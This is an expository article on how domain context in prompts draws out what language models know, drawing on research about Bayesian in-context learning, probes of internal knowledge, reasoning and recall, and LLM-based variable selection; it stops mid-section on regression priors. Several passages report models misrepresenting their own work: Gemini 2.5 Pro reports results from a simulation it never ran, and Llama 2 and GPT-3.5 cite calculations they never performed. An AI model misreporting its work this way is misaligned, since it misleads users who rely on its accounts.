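# Domain context in prompts: how it draws out what a language model knows, and when added detail helps or misleads

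## How a prompt draws on what a model has learned

A large language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to each possible continuation of a text. People use it by writing a prompt, which is the text to continue or the question to answer. Domain context is the part of a prompt that indicates what field, task or situation the question belongs to. It can be a single word such as "biology", or several paragraphs on how a set of data came about. Adding it often changes the answer, sometimes from wrong to right and sometimes the reverse, although the model itself is unchanged. This effect matters to people who write prompts. It also matters to people who test models, because a wrong answer may mean that the model never learned the fact, or only that the question failed to bring it out.

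Models read and write text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. During training, an algorithm adjusts billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the model gives high probability to the tokens that actually come next in a very large collection of documents. The weights hold whatever the model has retained of French grammar or cell biology, and they stay fixed in ordinary use. To produce an answer, the software computes a probability for each possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, write this as P_θ(Y | X = x), a distribution over responses Y given the input x, for a model with weights θ. Rewriting the prompt changes x but not θ, and the same weights can give quite different answers to two prompts that differ in one word.

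### Stored knowledge, elicited knowledge and accuracy

Stored knowledge is what a model's trained weights encode, whether or not a prompt brings it out. Elicited knowledge is what appears in or shapes the model's reply to a particular prompt. Accuracy is how well the reply matches the facts, and neither stored nor elicited knowledge guarantees it. For example, a model trained on many pages that repeat a popular error will store the error, and a well-aimed prompt will elicit it.

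Stored knowledge is hard to measure because nobody can look up a fact in a model's weights. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) inferred it from models' behaviour, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as the club where the band Oasis played its first show. To test storage, they gave a model the article up to the point where the fact appears, then either let it continue the text or asked it for the fact directly. To test recall, they asked four questions without the article, two in each direction (from the band to the club and from the club to the band). GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, leading models from OpenAI and Google, encoded 95–98% of the facts by this measure. When they couldn't reason first, they failed to recall between a quarter and a third.

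Part of that gap comes from the definitions. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two storage tasks, but it counted as known only if the model passed all four questions. For Gemini 3 Pro, storage fell from 99.5% for facts on the most visited pages to 94.5% for facts on the least visited, but recall of the stored facts fell much further, from 84.6% to 63.3%. Rewording a question made no significant difference. Recall improved when the prompt included the text that had probably surrounded the fact in training, which is about the most detailed form of domain context. Other researchers have found a related gap between the answers a model ranks highly internally and the ones it gives.

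Context also varies in detail. General context only names the field or task, while detailed context adds particulars such as definitions, data sources, numbers or circumstances. These particulars can give the model information that its weights lack, such as a patient's blood pressure this morning. Naming the field or task adds no such information, so when it improves an answer, the improvement must come from something the model had already learned.

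### Prompting as inference about a hidden task

After OpenAI released GPT-3 in 2020, users found that it did many tasks better when the prompt included a few solved examples. In *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, Reynolds and McDonell (2021) argued that the examples often helped the model locate a task it had already learned in training, although a common interpretation was that the model learned the task from the examples. Their argument also offers an explanation of why a label would help.

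The test task was translation from French to English. Ten sentence pairs are too few to teach a model French, so it must rely mainly on vocabulary and grammar it has already learned. On the larger of the two models tested, OpenAI's original prompt format scored 27.9 with ten examples and 18.7 with none on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. A bare layout, with "French:" before the sentence and "English:" after it, scored 33.3 with no examples. Adding one example to that layout lowered the score to 27.6, apparently because the model treated the example as part of a continuing story.

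The experiment does not show that examples never teach anything. It covers one task, the smaller model did slightly better with the ten examples, and OpenAI had published a higher score, 38.3, for 64 examples, a test that Reynolds and McDonell could not rerun. The failures support the idea of location better than the averages do. When OpenAI's prompt without examples failed, the model often wrote another French sentence, or a row of blanks as if for a student to fill in, rather than a bad translation. Reynolds and McDonell explained that the model's probabilities cover the ways *any* writer might continue a text. An ambiguous prompt is consistent with many possible writers, most of whom a good prompt would rule out.

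Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave a similar idea a mathematical form. They started from the observation that documents hang together. A short biography tends to run from a name to a nationality to an occupation, and a model that has to predict the next word of one does better if it works out what kind of document it is in. A prompt which states that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, and then begins a sentence about Marie Curie, makes "Polish" the likeliest next word for the same reason. If z stands for the hidden task or domain, then

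p(answer | prompt) = Σ_z p(answer | prompt, z) · p(z | prompt)

where the sum runs over every candidate z. The factor p(answer | prompt, z) is the probability of the answer if z is the right task. The factor p(z | prompt) is the weight that z receives once the model has processed the prompt. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, that weight is proportional to p(prompt | z) · p(z), or how well z accounts for the words of the prompt, multiplied by how common z was in training.

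The formula also shows why several consistent clues work better than one. After n examples, the weight of a wrong task relative to the right one behaves like exp(n · r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio of the wrong task to the right one per example. If r is negative, this relative weight shrinks exponentially as examples are added. Xie and colleagues proved a result of this kind for documents generated by a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple statistical processes for producing sequences. The proof requires each example to carry enough information about the task to outweigh the prompt's unnatural transitions, such as a jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", which would not occur in a real biography.

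They also trained small models on about ten million tokens from five artificial "concepts". Accuracy rose with more examples and with longer ones. The examples did not help when the prompts came from five concepts absent from training.

That last result does not fully hold for larger models. The 2023 paper *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* separates task recognition, in which the prompt calls up a mapping the model already has, from task learning, in which the model picks up a new mapping from input–label pairs. Recognition worked in small models and improved little with size, while learning improved much more with larger models and more examples. The idea that prompts only locate tasks therefore fits a one-word label better than it fits a prompt with dozens of worked examples.

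### A worked example

Suppose that a question contains the word "cell" and that nothing else in it settles which kind of cell is meant. All the numbers here are invented. The model gives biology a weight of 0.7, telephones 0.2 and prisons 0.1. The right answer, which is a biological one, has probability 0.9 if the domain is biology and 0.05 otherwise. Then

p(right answer) = 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.05 = 0.645

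If the user adds the label "biology", the weight on biology rises to 0.98 and the total becomes 0.98 × 0.9 + 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.883. If the user instead adds a stray detail, such as that the question came up during a visit to a prison, the weight on biology might fall to 0.35 and the total to 0.35 × 0.9 + 0.65 × 0.05 = 0.3475. The extra context then makes the answer worse, even though the model still stores everything it stored before.

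Finally, suppose the model answers only 40% of such biology questions correctly, so the 0.9 becomes 0.4. Even if the label makes the domain certain, the chance of a correct answer is at most 0.4, because the label can only draw on what the model has already learned.

Experiments show both halves of this. *To Know or Not To Know?* (Sedova, Litschko and colleagues, 2024) tested six models of that time on 49 ambiguous names, such as Apple and Amazon. It asked for a property that fits only one meaning, such as a founding year or a colour, with or without a word for the type of thing. The type word raised the share of correct readings from 85.4% to 99.0% for the meaning a model favoured by default, and from 74.5% to 85.1% for the other meaning. The default tended to be the more popular meaning, as the p(z) term would suggest, and it sometimes persisted despite the type word. When asked for the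 birth date of "a person Boeing", one model replied that Boeing is a corporation. These scores measure which meaning the model adopted, not whether the date or colour was right.

Baan and colleagues measured factual accuracy on 1,832 real search questions, a little over half of them ambiguous. One asks for the female singer on "Gimme Shelter", who was Merry Clayton on the record and Lisa Fischer on tour. Replacing the ambiguous questions with clarified ones raised the accuracy of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 59.1% to 68.7% over the whole set. The much smaller Qwen3-8B went from 33.1% to 33.7%. Baan and colleagues conclude that some models lack the facts needed to answer the clearer question, which is the 40% case above. They also acknowledge that a model may keep its default reading despite the clarification. In the formula, a low p(answer | prompt, z) and a p(z | prompt) that doesn't change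 can both keep the total low.

### How closely models follow the formula

The formula is hard to fault because any probability distribution can be split up this way once z is defined. But the account also claims that models weigh the candidates sensibly and shift the weights as Bayes' rule requires when the prompt contains new evidence, which could turn out to be false.

Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, tested this with an artificial language whose hidden domain they controlled. Five steps turn a start symbol into a sentence, and each step uses one of two sets of rules, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. The five choices are the sentence's metadata, like a tag that gives a web page's source. One group of small models trained on sentences without metadata. In the other groups, half of the training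 sentences had labels for the first choice, the first three or all five, depending on the group. At test time, every model received only the opening symbols of a sentence, without labels, and had to complete it grammatically. The table gives the share of correct completions.

| Labels in training | 5-symbol prompt | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.810 | 0.834 | 0.816 | 0.834 |
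| First choice | 0.802 | 0.820 | 0.884 | 0.860 |
| First three | 0.072 | 0.884 | 0.878 | 0.856 |
| All five | 0.000 | 0.740 | 0.830 | 0.824 |

When prompts had only five symbols, the models trained on full labels failed every time. Higuchi and colleagues also trained simple classifiers to identify the hidden grammar from the models' internal states. On the shortest prompts, the classifiers did about as well as chance for models trained with three or five labels. With 50 or 100 symbols, these models largely caught up with the unlabelled ones at inferring the grammar but did not overtake them. Labels helped only in completing sentences from longer prompts, by a few points, and even then models trained with all five labels had no clear advantage.

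The two factors of the formula explain this fairly well. A model that often sees the label gets good practice at p(answer | prompt, z) but poor practice at p(z | prompt), because z is already supplied in half of its training. Without the label, it does poorly on short prompts. When the researchers put the labels back at test time, the same models predicted the next symbol much better. So working out the domain seems to be a separate skill, which a model can lack even if it handles each domain competently.

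How far this applies to ordinary text is less certain. *Beyond URLs*, a 2025 study of language models trained with labels on their documents, found that with fine-grained labels a model needed only 60 billion training tokens to match the results it would usually reach with 100 billion, while coarse labels did not noticeably speed up training. It also found that a document's topic was easier to read from the internal states of models trained with labels, whereas the artificial language showed the opposite for short prompts. Length may explain the difference, since a web page usually gives far more evidence of its topic than five symbols do.

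An earlier test gave more direct evidence against the Bayesian account. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, imagined a model that has seen the results of 50 patients in a drug trial and must predict another. If the model is Bayesian, first generating more patients from its own predictions should not change its forecast, averaged over many repetitions, because made-up patients add no information. In three experiments with synthetic data, models including Llama 2 and GPT-4 violated this rule in some settings. Their predictions held steady over short runs but drifted over longer ones.

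In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) asked newer models to state their probabilities outright. They invented proteins with made-up names, so that no model could have read about them, and put every relevant number in the prompt. In one case, four candidate proteins were equally likely at the start. A single measurement then practically excluded two of them, and was about 29 times as probable under "Xylocorein" as under "Nebulase". Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.967 for Xylocorein and 0.033 for Nebulase. Google's Gemma 4 31B, answering at once, gave 0.643 and 0.357, so it favoured the right protein but with far too little confidence. Weaker models did not do noticeably better than chance.

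These errors led the models to assign the true protein a final probability at least 30 percentage points lower than an exact Bayesian procedure did when they used their own probabilities to choose further experiments.

Reasoning, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, changed this almost completely. With reasoning on, the same Gemma model listed the candidates, calculated each likelihood in turn and arrived at exactly 0.967 and 0.033. Across the simpler protein problems, reasoning models came close to the exact answer however many measurements they received, and most of the remaining mistakes were in arithmetic. Reasoning alone was not enough on harder problems, where no formula gives the answer and the usual method is to simulate. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the right method but reported results from a simulation it had never run, giving one protein a probability of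 0.847 when the correct value was 0.261. When it had a tool that runs code, it ran the simulation and got 0.266.

Filbry and colleagues tested the model's stated beliefs by listing the hypotheses and asking it for the probability of each. Users don't normally ask a model how likely it is that "cell" means a biological cell. A model could be poor at calculating such probabilities and still respond sensibly to a label, or calculate them well and respond poorly to a label. The study is therefore better evidence of what a model can work out from detailed context than of the unstated guess at a domain that the formula describes.

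Reasoning does affect that guess in another way, because the intermediate text becomes part of the context for everything the model writes next. This helps even where there is nothing to calculate. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that models built for reasoning had stored but could not recall directly, and at most about a fifth of those they had not stored. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found a similar benefit on simple factual questions. They also found that when a model made up a fact while reasoning, its final answer was more likely to be wrong, and that favouring lines of reasoning free of invented facts made the answers more accurate.

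## Correct answers a model ranks highly but does not give

When a model answers wrongly, it may still have rated the correct answer a close second. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) therefore measures knowledge by scoring many candidate answers to the same question and checking how well the scores separate correct answers from wrong ones. It compares scores based on the model's output probabilities with scores based on the numbers the model computes internally.

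### Knowledge as a ranking

Take a question q with a set A of correct answers and a set W of plausible wrong ones. A includes different wordings of the same answer, such as "NYC" and "New York City". A scoring method S gives every answer a number, and

K(q, S) = (number of pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (|A| × |W|)

where |A| and |W| are the sizes of the two sets. Random scores would give about 0.5. The full definition averages K over every way of phrasing the question, although the experiment used only one phrasing for each.

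Suppose a question has two correct answers and five wrong ones, which makes ten pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. If an internal score orders nine of them correctly and an external score orders six, the values of K are 0.9 and 0.6. The relative gap is (0.9 − 0.6) / 0.6 = 50%. A rise from 0.3 to 0.45 is also a relative gap of 50%, so the percentage is a poor guide to how good either score is. K is also less strict than accuracy. A wrong answer in first place puts only two of the ten pairs in the wrong order, so a model can have a K of 0.8 and still answer wrongly.

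The external scores use only the model's output probabilities. One is the probability of generating the answer a, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(a | q) = ∏ P(aᵢ | q, a₁ … aᵢ₋₁)

Another score adjusts this product of token probabilities for length, because each extra token lowers it. A third, called P(True), is the probability the model gives to "correct" when asked whether a proposed answer to a question is correct.

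The internal score comes from activations, the numbers that each layer of a model computes as it processes text. The researchers gave the model a question and a candidate answer and recorded its activations. They then trained a probe, here a simple classifier that multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is correct. They trained one probe per layer on 2,000 questions, each with one correct and one wrong answer, and kept the probe that did best on a separate set of about 200 questions.

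### What the experiment found

The researchers tested Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, which are small enough to run many times. They gave each model about 1,700 questions, such as who someone is married to, who wrote a book, which company makes a product or which label represents a musician. These questions have one clear answer that is hard to guess. For each question, the researchers collected the model's default answer and 1,000 random samples, and used another model to judge which were correct. The reference answer did not come up for 64% of questions, so they added it in those cases.

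The probe had a higher K than the best external score for every model and question type. The relative gap averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. P(True) was always the best external score, so the models were better at recognising a correct answer than at producing one. For Llama, asking the model to check an answer recovered much of the ordering that the plain question did not bring out.

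One question asked which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its name with a BMW engine. The candidates included two correct answers ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four wrong ones, making eight pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. The probability of generating the answer ordered three pairs correctly, the version adjusted for length two, P(True) five and the probe all eight. But the probe rated "Volvo Buses" only 0.465 likely to be correct and "Volvo" 0.080, so it would have rejected both if used to classify each answer as correct or wrong. Including the word "bus" in the question might have resolved the ambiguity, though the researchers did not try it.

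For 56% of questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of questions, the model never produced the correct answer, but the probe ranked it above every wrong candidate once the researchers added it to the list. The figure was 7.2% under a stricter count that also required the model to give the correct answer a probability below 1%.

Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy only slightly, from 21.2% to 23.7%. If the correct answer had always been among the candidates, accuracy would have reached 32.0%. Choosing a correct answer whenever the models had sampled one would have given 44.3%, so in many cases the probe scored a wrong answer above a correct one.

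### Whether the probe adds the knowledge itself

Researchers have long been wary of probes because a probe is itself a trained model. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) summarises the objection that probing can confuse what the probe learns with what the activations contain, and that it can reveal features the model does not use.

Gekhman and colleagues removed overlaps between the training and test questions so that the probe could not memorise the test facts. They took the wrong answers used in training from the model itself, because a probe trained on invented ones might learn only to spot answers to which the model assigns low probability. They also trained the probe mostly on questions the model could answer, so that it would learn to tell right answers from wrong ones rather than detect questions the model cannot answer. These controls make it unlikely that the probe supplied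 the facts, but they do not show that the model could have used the information.

A probe can also do well by picking up which questions are hard. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict from the question alone whether a model would answer it correctly. Probes on another model's activations did about as well, partly because the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of questions in factual tasks. Where the models differed, probes on the model's own activations did about 5% better on factual questions and no better in mathematics. Difficulty matters less for *Inside-Out*, because K compares answers to the same question.

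In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) raise a different doubt, that the output probabilities may already contain most of the "hidden" information. They asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered yes every time. Given one valid and one invalid conclusion, a probe would rank the valid one higher about 96% of the time, and comparing the model's scores for "yes" and "no" would do so 89% of the time. The scores were biased so strongly towards yes that these differences never changed the answer. Moving the cut-off between yes and no raised accuracy from 50% to 81%, and including four worked examples in the prompt had almost the same effect. In the 8-billion-weight version, the probe's advantage in ranking was less than one percentage point.

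A misplaced cut-off cannot explain the *Inside-Out* gap, because adding the same amount to every answer's score does not change how the answers rank. The probe also beat P(True), which is very close to the yes–no comparison. Villuri and colleagues have another finding that is harder to dismiss. When they had models write out conclusions instead of judging them, a classifier that used only ten visible features of the text, such as length and format, matched or beat the probes. *Inside-Out* compares its probe with the model's own scores, not with such a classifier. Its candidate answers were mostly short names of the same type, which leaves fewer clues of this kind, though perhaps still some.

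Ruscio and Thompson (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, tested eight models on 500 factual questions each and looked at cases where the model did not rank the correct first token highest. In 27–31% of these failures, a trained probe could still pick out that token from among decoys. A control probe trained on random labels did so in only 10–15%, so training alone does not explain the result. But only 10–16% of failures were cases where three different ways of reading the activations all succeeded. Therefore, which facts count as hidden depends a good deal on the method.

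They also tested whether the model could use the information. For 18 to 45 cases per model, they found two prompt layouts for the same question, one that produced the correct answer and one that did not. They copied activations from the successful run into the failed one, about three-quarters of the way through the network, and let the model finish. This corrected the first token in 56–89% of cases, against 0–12% when the activations came from a different question. So prompt layout can determine whether the model gives a fact, and the later layers can use the fact when it reaches them strongly enough.

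Ruscio and Thompson directly strengthened the signal for the correct first token, which requires knowing the answer. That token then ranked first in 83–92% of failures, but the full answer was correct in only 30.5–38.0%. Failures were no easier to repair when the correct token could be read from the model's activations.

Finally, *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned, rather than whether its answer is true. If so, an error that rests on a strong association produces activations much like those of a correct memory. Probes should then have most trouble with common mistakes, and a high probe score is weaker evidence of knowledge than it seems.

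### Missing facts and failed recall

How far these results extend to larger models depends on why those models make mistakes. The Wikipedia tests by Calderon and colleagues suggest that failed recall accounts for more of the errors as models grow. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not stored and could not answer questions about fell from 85% with 1 billion weights to 23% with 27 billion. Over the same range, the share that it had stored but could not recall grew to as much as 40% when the model answered without reasoning. For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, failed recall accounted for more than 70% of errors.

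Their results also agree with the finding that models recognise more than they can produce. GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of stored facts when the question followed the order of the original article, but 74% when the question reversed that order. In multiple-choice form, the reversed questions were no harder than the others.

A model can still fail to store facts that were in its training data. *The Cost of Compression (2026)* gives a theoretical reason. Picking one of 1,024 equally likely answers takes ten bits of information, and a model with less memory than that for each such fact must get some of them wrong. Wikipedia is also a favourable test, since it covers fairly prominent facts and developers are likely to include it in training. In specialised fields with little published text, more of the errors may come from facts the model did not store.

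Reasoning also helps models recall answers to trivia questions. Ma and Hewitt (2026) found in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* that GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, answered 45.2% of one set correctly without reasoning and 60.1% with it. When models already reasoned, telling them to "think step-by-step" added only 0.8 percentage points on average. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised GPT-OSS-20B's score to 70.0% on the trivia questions, but only from 3.5% to 4.1% on SimpleQA, a much harder set.

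In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman and colleagues tested whether reasoning helps a model produce correct answers that repeated sampling alone misses. They sampled up to 100 answers per question and counted the questions with at least one correct answer. Reasoning raised this count for all three models on both sets of questions, and nearly doubled it in some cases.

Part of the benefit of reasoning came from extra computation alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 20.6% on SimpleQA without reasoning and 26.2% when its reasoning was replaced with "Let me think." repeated to the same length. More filler raised accuracy up to about 2,000 tokens and then lowered it. No amount of filler matched real reasoning, so the content of the reasoning, often a list of related facts, also mattered.

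### Giving a model its own facts as context

Researchers had already used such lists deliberately. Generated-knowledge prompting, a method from 2022, asked a model for relevant facts before it answered, but it needed hand-written examples for each type of question. Yu, An and Schubert (2024) simplified the method in *Language Models Benefit from Preparation with Elicited Knowledge*. They asked a model to list facts relevant to a question without answering it, then pasted the list and the question into a new conversation with the same model. They started a new conversation because models seem to give more weight to what a user tells them than to their own earlier output.

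They wrote 100 questions about materials, such as whether a golf ball or a clear vase is less likely to share a material with a mosquito net. They also took 200 questions from each of three existing sets. The table shows average accuracy, in per cent, for three models with 14 to 35 billion weights.

| Questions | Asked directly | Step by step | Facts and answer in one reply | Facts pasted into a new conversation |
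|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared materials | 58.7 | 65.3 | 65.7 | 67.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 76.7 | 73.8 | 78.7 | 79.8 |
| StrategyQA | 70.8 | 73.2 | 76.0 | 77.8 |
| OpenBookQA | 85.8 | 80.2 | 85.5 | 85.8 |

Compared with asking directly, the method gained 9.0, 3.2, 7.0 and 0 percentage points. On OpenBookQA, each of the three models scored exactly the same both ways, which may be a coincidence or an error in the published table. Most of the gain seems to come from listing facts at all, since doing everything in one reply was at most two points worse. With so few questions, differences of that size could easily be due to chance.

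Yu and colleagues also tried a more specific request, for the parts of each object and the material of each part. This raised the average on the materials questions only from 67.7% to 69.0%, though one model gained eight points and another lost eight. Models with 7 or 8 billion weights still scored close to chance even when the researchers gave them the correct materials, so they evidently could not use those facts.

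*Thinking to Recall* tests this idea with better controls. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash had mentioned while reasoning, removed any statement that gave the answer away, and supplied the rest as context with reasoning switched off. The facts helped considerably more than meaningless text of similar length and recovered most of the benefit of reasoning. For example, when asked for the tenth king of Nepal, the model first answered "Jitari Malla". It correctly named Birendra when given its own list of the earlier kings, but named the seventh king when given filler instead.

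A list like this can also pass a mistake on to the second instance. In the Rochester study's example, the first instance wrote "mosque nets" for mosquito nets and misspelt the name of a plastic, and both errors went into the second prompt as "facts that are relevant". These were harmless, but a wrong material would have gone into the prompt the same way. If models do give more weight to a user's text than to their own, the second instance may be less likely to correct it.

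The Rochester study did not count how often this happened, but work by Gekhman and colleagues gives some idea of how much it may matter. They checked Gemini's reasoning with web searches and found that invented facts were linked to wrong answers. On SimpleQA, 41.4% of attempts with only correct facts ended in a correct answer, against 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. On simpler questions about people, books and products, the figures were 71.1% and 32.2%. Hard questions tend to produce both false facts and wrong answers, which explains some of the difference, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question.

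### Whether a domain label is enough

None of these studies shows that a domain label alone closes the gap between internal and external scores. *Inside-Out* used one fixed, unoptimised instruction for each model, which called the question "entity-centric" but named no field. The other studies either added much more than a label (about 100 words of the source article, a list of related facts or four worked examples) or changed the layout of the prompt.

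A direct test would measure K for both the internal and external scores, with and without the label. Both scores are needed because the activations also depend on the prompt, so a label could improve both rankings and make answers more accurate without narrowing the gap between them.

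## Choosing variables and guessing effects from a task description

Statistical work often needs looser knowledge than single facts, such as which measurements are likely to help predict heart failure and whether each one goes with a higher or lower risk. Most statistical methods estimate this from the numbers alone and ignore the column names. Several groups have instead given a language model the column names and a description of the task, but none of the numbers. They used GPT-3 and models released between 2023 and early 2025, all far weaker than current ones, so the differences between prompts matter more here than the scores.

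### Yes-or-no judgements about variables

Choi, Cundy and colleagues (2022), in *LMPriors*, asked GPT-3 whether each variable in a dataset would help to predict a given outcome. Their prompt opened with a short account of the task, for instance that a medical institute wants to predict breast cancer from features of cell nuclei. Four made-up variables followed, each with a description, a verdict and a reason. One was the patient's name, with the verdict "N" for no. The prompt ended with the name and description of a real variable and a blank for the answer. The score of the variable was

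score = log p(yes | prompt) − log p(no | prompt)

and the researchers kept every variable whose score exceeded a threshold.

In the first test, the researchers mixed the columns of two unrelated datasets, such as house prices and wine quality, and checked whether GPT-3 could tell which ones belonged to the task. For three of the pairs, GPT-3's scores separated the two sets of columns completely. When breast cancer data was mixed with census data on income, GPT-3 kept a few census variables, including age and gender, which are relevant to breast cancer. Adding thirty tumour measurements to the income data lowered a classifier's accuracy from 89.5% to 85.1%, and using only the columns GPT-3 selected brought it back to 89.5%. However, the test set had only about 114 rows, so the difference amounts to five predictions.

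A harder test used 281 variables from the US census to predict whether a person's commute takes more than 20 minutes. GPT-3 kept 59 of them. A logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, was right 94% of the time with all 281 variables and 95% with the 59. Another type of classifier improved much more, from 74% to 83%. Accuracy of 95% suggests that some variables nearly determined the answer, and the census files do include when people leave for work and when they arrive.

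Choi and colleagues also asked GPT-3 which of two variables causes the other, using pairs such as altitude and rainfall. GPT-3 chose the right direction 83.5% of the time, while an algorithm that used only the measurements was right 58.7% of the time. Adding the two sets of log-probabilities gave 84.5%, so the measurements added little to what GPT-3 inferred from the variable names. The pairs had been public since 2016, so GPT-3's training data may have included text about some of them.

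In their last experiment, a simulated robot had to cross an island, and nothing in its training otherwise discouraged it from entering the water. The researchers told GPT-3 in the task description that the robot "is not waterproof" and asked it to judge squares at various distances from the water. When they turned these judgements into rewards, the robot entered the water about 2,900 times during training instead of 8,300. They did not try the prompt without that sentence, and in general did not vary their descriptions, so the experiments cannot separate the effect of the description from that of the names or the worked examples.

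### Scoring, ranking and selecting in sequence

Jeong, Lipton and Ravikumar (2024), in *LLM-Select*, did vary the prompt. They tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and three sizes of Llama 2, with three ways of choosing variables:

- **Scoring.** The model sees the outcome and the name of one variable, and gives that variable an importance between 0 and 1. The researchers repeat this for every variable and keep the highest scores.
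- **Ranking.** The model sees all the names at once and puts them in order.
- **Selecting in sequence.** The model picks one variable. The researchers fit a prediction model with it, add the resulting performance to the prompt and ask for the next variable, and so on.

Scoring and ranking use no data, while sequential selection uses a little, because the model gets feedback on how well its choices have worked so far.

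The main comparison was with methods that do use the data. The best known is the LASSO, a form of regression that minimises the prediction error plus a penalty, λ Σ|wⱼ|, on the total size of the weights wⱼ. As λ grows, more weights become exactly zero, and the variables with nonzero weights are selected. Names alone were not guaranteed to compete with these methods, because two datasets can have identical column names but quite different patterns, depending on who is in them.

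Jeong and colleagues used fourteen small datasets with roughly 10 to 70 columns each, on subjects such as credit risk, diabetes, wine and house prices. Four of them appeared in 2023, after the cutoff dates of the models' training data. For each method, they kept the top 10% of variables, then 20% and so on up to 100%, and trained a simple prediction model each time. They then plotted the model's score against the share of variables kept and measured the area under the curve, which is roughly the average score across all the shares. The table gives the results for the four newer datasets. Higher is better for the first two, but the numbers for the other two are errors, so lower is better.

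| Dataset | Random choice | LASSO | GPT-4, scoring | GPT-4, ranking | GPT-4, in sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian car prices | 0.786 | 0.914 | 0.887 | 0.900 | 0.902 |
| YouTube subscribers | 0.695 | 0.826 | 0.847 | 0.855 | 0.845 |
| Basketball points | 1.180 | 0.063 | 0.158 | 0.121 | 0.060 |
| New York ride fares | 3.156 | 1.621 | 1.976 | 2.098 | 1.704 |

GPT-4's scores beat random choice on all fourteen datasets but beat the LASSO on only three, although most of the losses were small. Jeong and colleagues call this "competitive", which is fair for a method that uses no values from the data, but using the data still helped. Small margins should be given little weight because the published tables are not fully consistent. One table lists 0.158 for the scoring method on the basketball data, and another lists 0.062.

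The way the researchers asked mattered more for the weaker models. GPT-3.5 did better on thirteen of the fourteen datasets when it ranked the whole list than when it scored one variable at a time, and the largest Llama 2 did better on twelve. GPT-4 did about equally well either way. The full list is itself a kind of context, since it shows which other variables were measured and could be chosen instead.

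The scores do not come from any calculation, even when a model's explanation describes one. GPT-4 gave the number of times a patient had been pregnant a score of 0.7 as a predictor of diabetes, and its reply to a follow-up question was that it had calculated nothing. GPT-3.5 gave 0.6 and produced a sum that came to 0.7, followed by a meaningless correction. The middle-sized Llama 2 gave 0.8 and attributed the score to a regression it had trained on data it did not have. Changing the scale from 0–1 to 8–24 altered the order of the variables somewhat, though less for larger models. Larger models' scores also agreed better with standard statistical measures of importance, but not with any one measure in particular.

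Larger tests used seven datasets with about 3,000 columns each. Four came from the US census, this time without the variables that reveal the answer. The other three came from the records of 38,976 intensive-care patients, and the task was to predict chronic kidney disease, chronic lung disease or heart failure from the first 24 hours of a stay. GPT-4 had to judge only 238 to 277 variable names in the census sets and 148 in the hospital sets. The rest of the columns came from splitting these variables into categories and four-hour periods.

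When the researchers kept the top 30% of variables, GPT-4's choice gave the best average result of any method on the census data. On the hospital data, it tied with one data-driven method and clearly beat another. Access to the hospital records requires special permission, and the researchers built these three datasets themselves, so GPT-4 cannot have been trained on them in this form, although its training data no doubt included a great deal about creatinine and kidney disease.

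### Six versions of the prompt

The plain scoring prompt contained an instruction, the outcome, the variable's name and the required format. Jeong and colleagues tried adding a description of the dataset, which they wrote by hand from its public documentation. It covered details such as how the data were collected and from whom. They also tried adding one example, a variable from the same dataset with a score assigned by a person. They tested prompts with no example, with the example alone and with the example plus the reasoning behind its score, each with and without the description, for six designs in total. For each design they took either the model's most likely answer or the average of five random ones.

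No prompt design consistently improved selection across the five models. Some additions made GPT-3.5 and the middle-sized Llama 2 worse. GPT-4 was much less sensitive to the changes and generally improved slightly with the extra context. The researchers concluded that the plain prompt is a strong default.

Even the plain prompt gave the model some context. A request to rate "blood pressure" as a predictor of "heart failure" identifies the field and the task, and when the researchers replaced the names with placeholders, GPT-4 no longer beat random choice. The test therefore measures how much a description adds when the names are already informative. The examples could not add much either, because the researchers deliberately chose variables whose relevance was obvious.

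The results are also averages over fourteen datasets, so the description could have mattered in a few of them without changing the average much. It should matter most where a dataset departs from the usual pattern. For example, in data from a clinic that only treats people with high blood pressure, blood pressure would be a poor predictor of heart failure, and a model could not infer that from the variable's name. Jeong and colleagues list such cases among the limits of their method but did not test them separately.

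### Priors in a regression

A ranking gives no indication of how large an effect is or in which direction it goes. Linear regression needs both. It predicts an outcome y from variables x₁ to x_d as

y = w₀ + w₁x₁ + … + w_d x_d + noise

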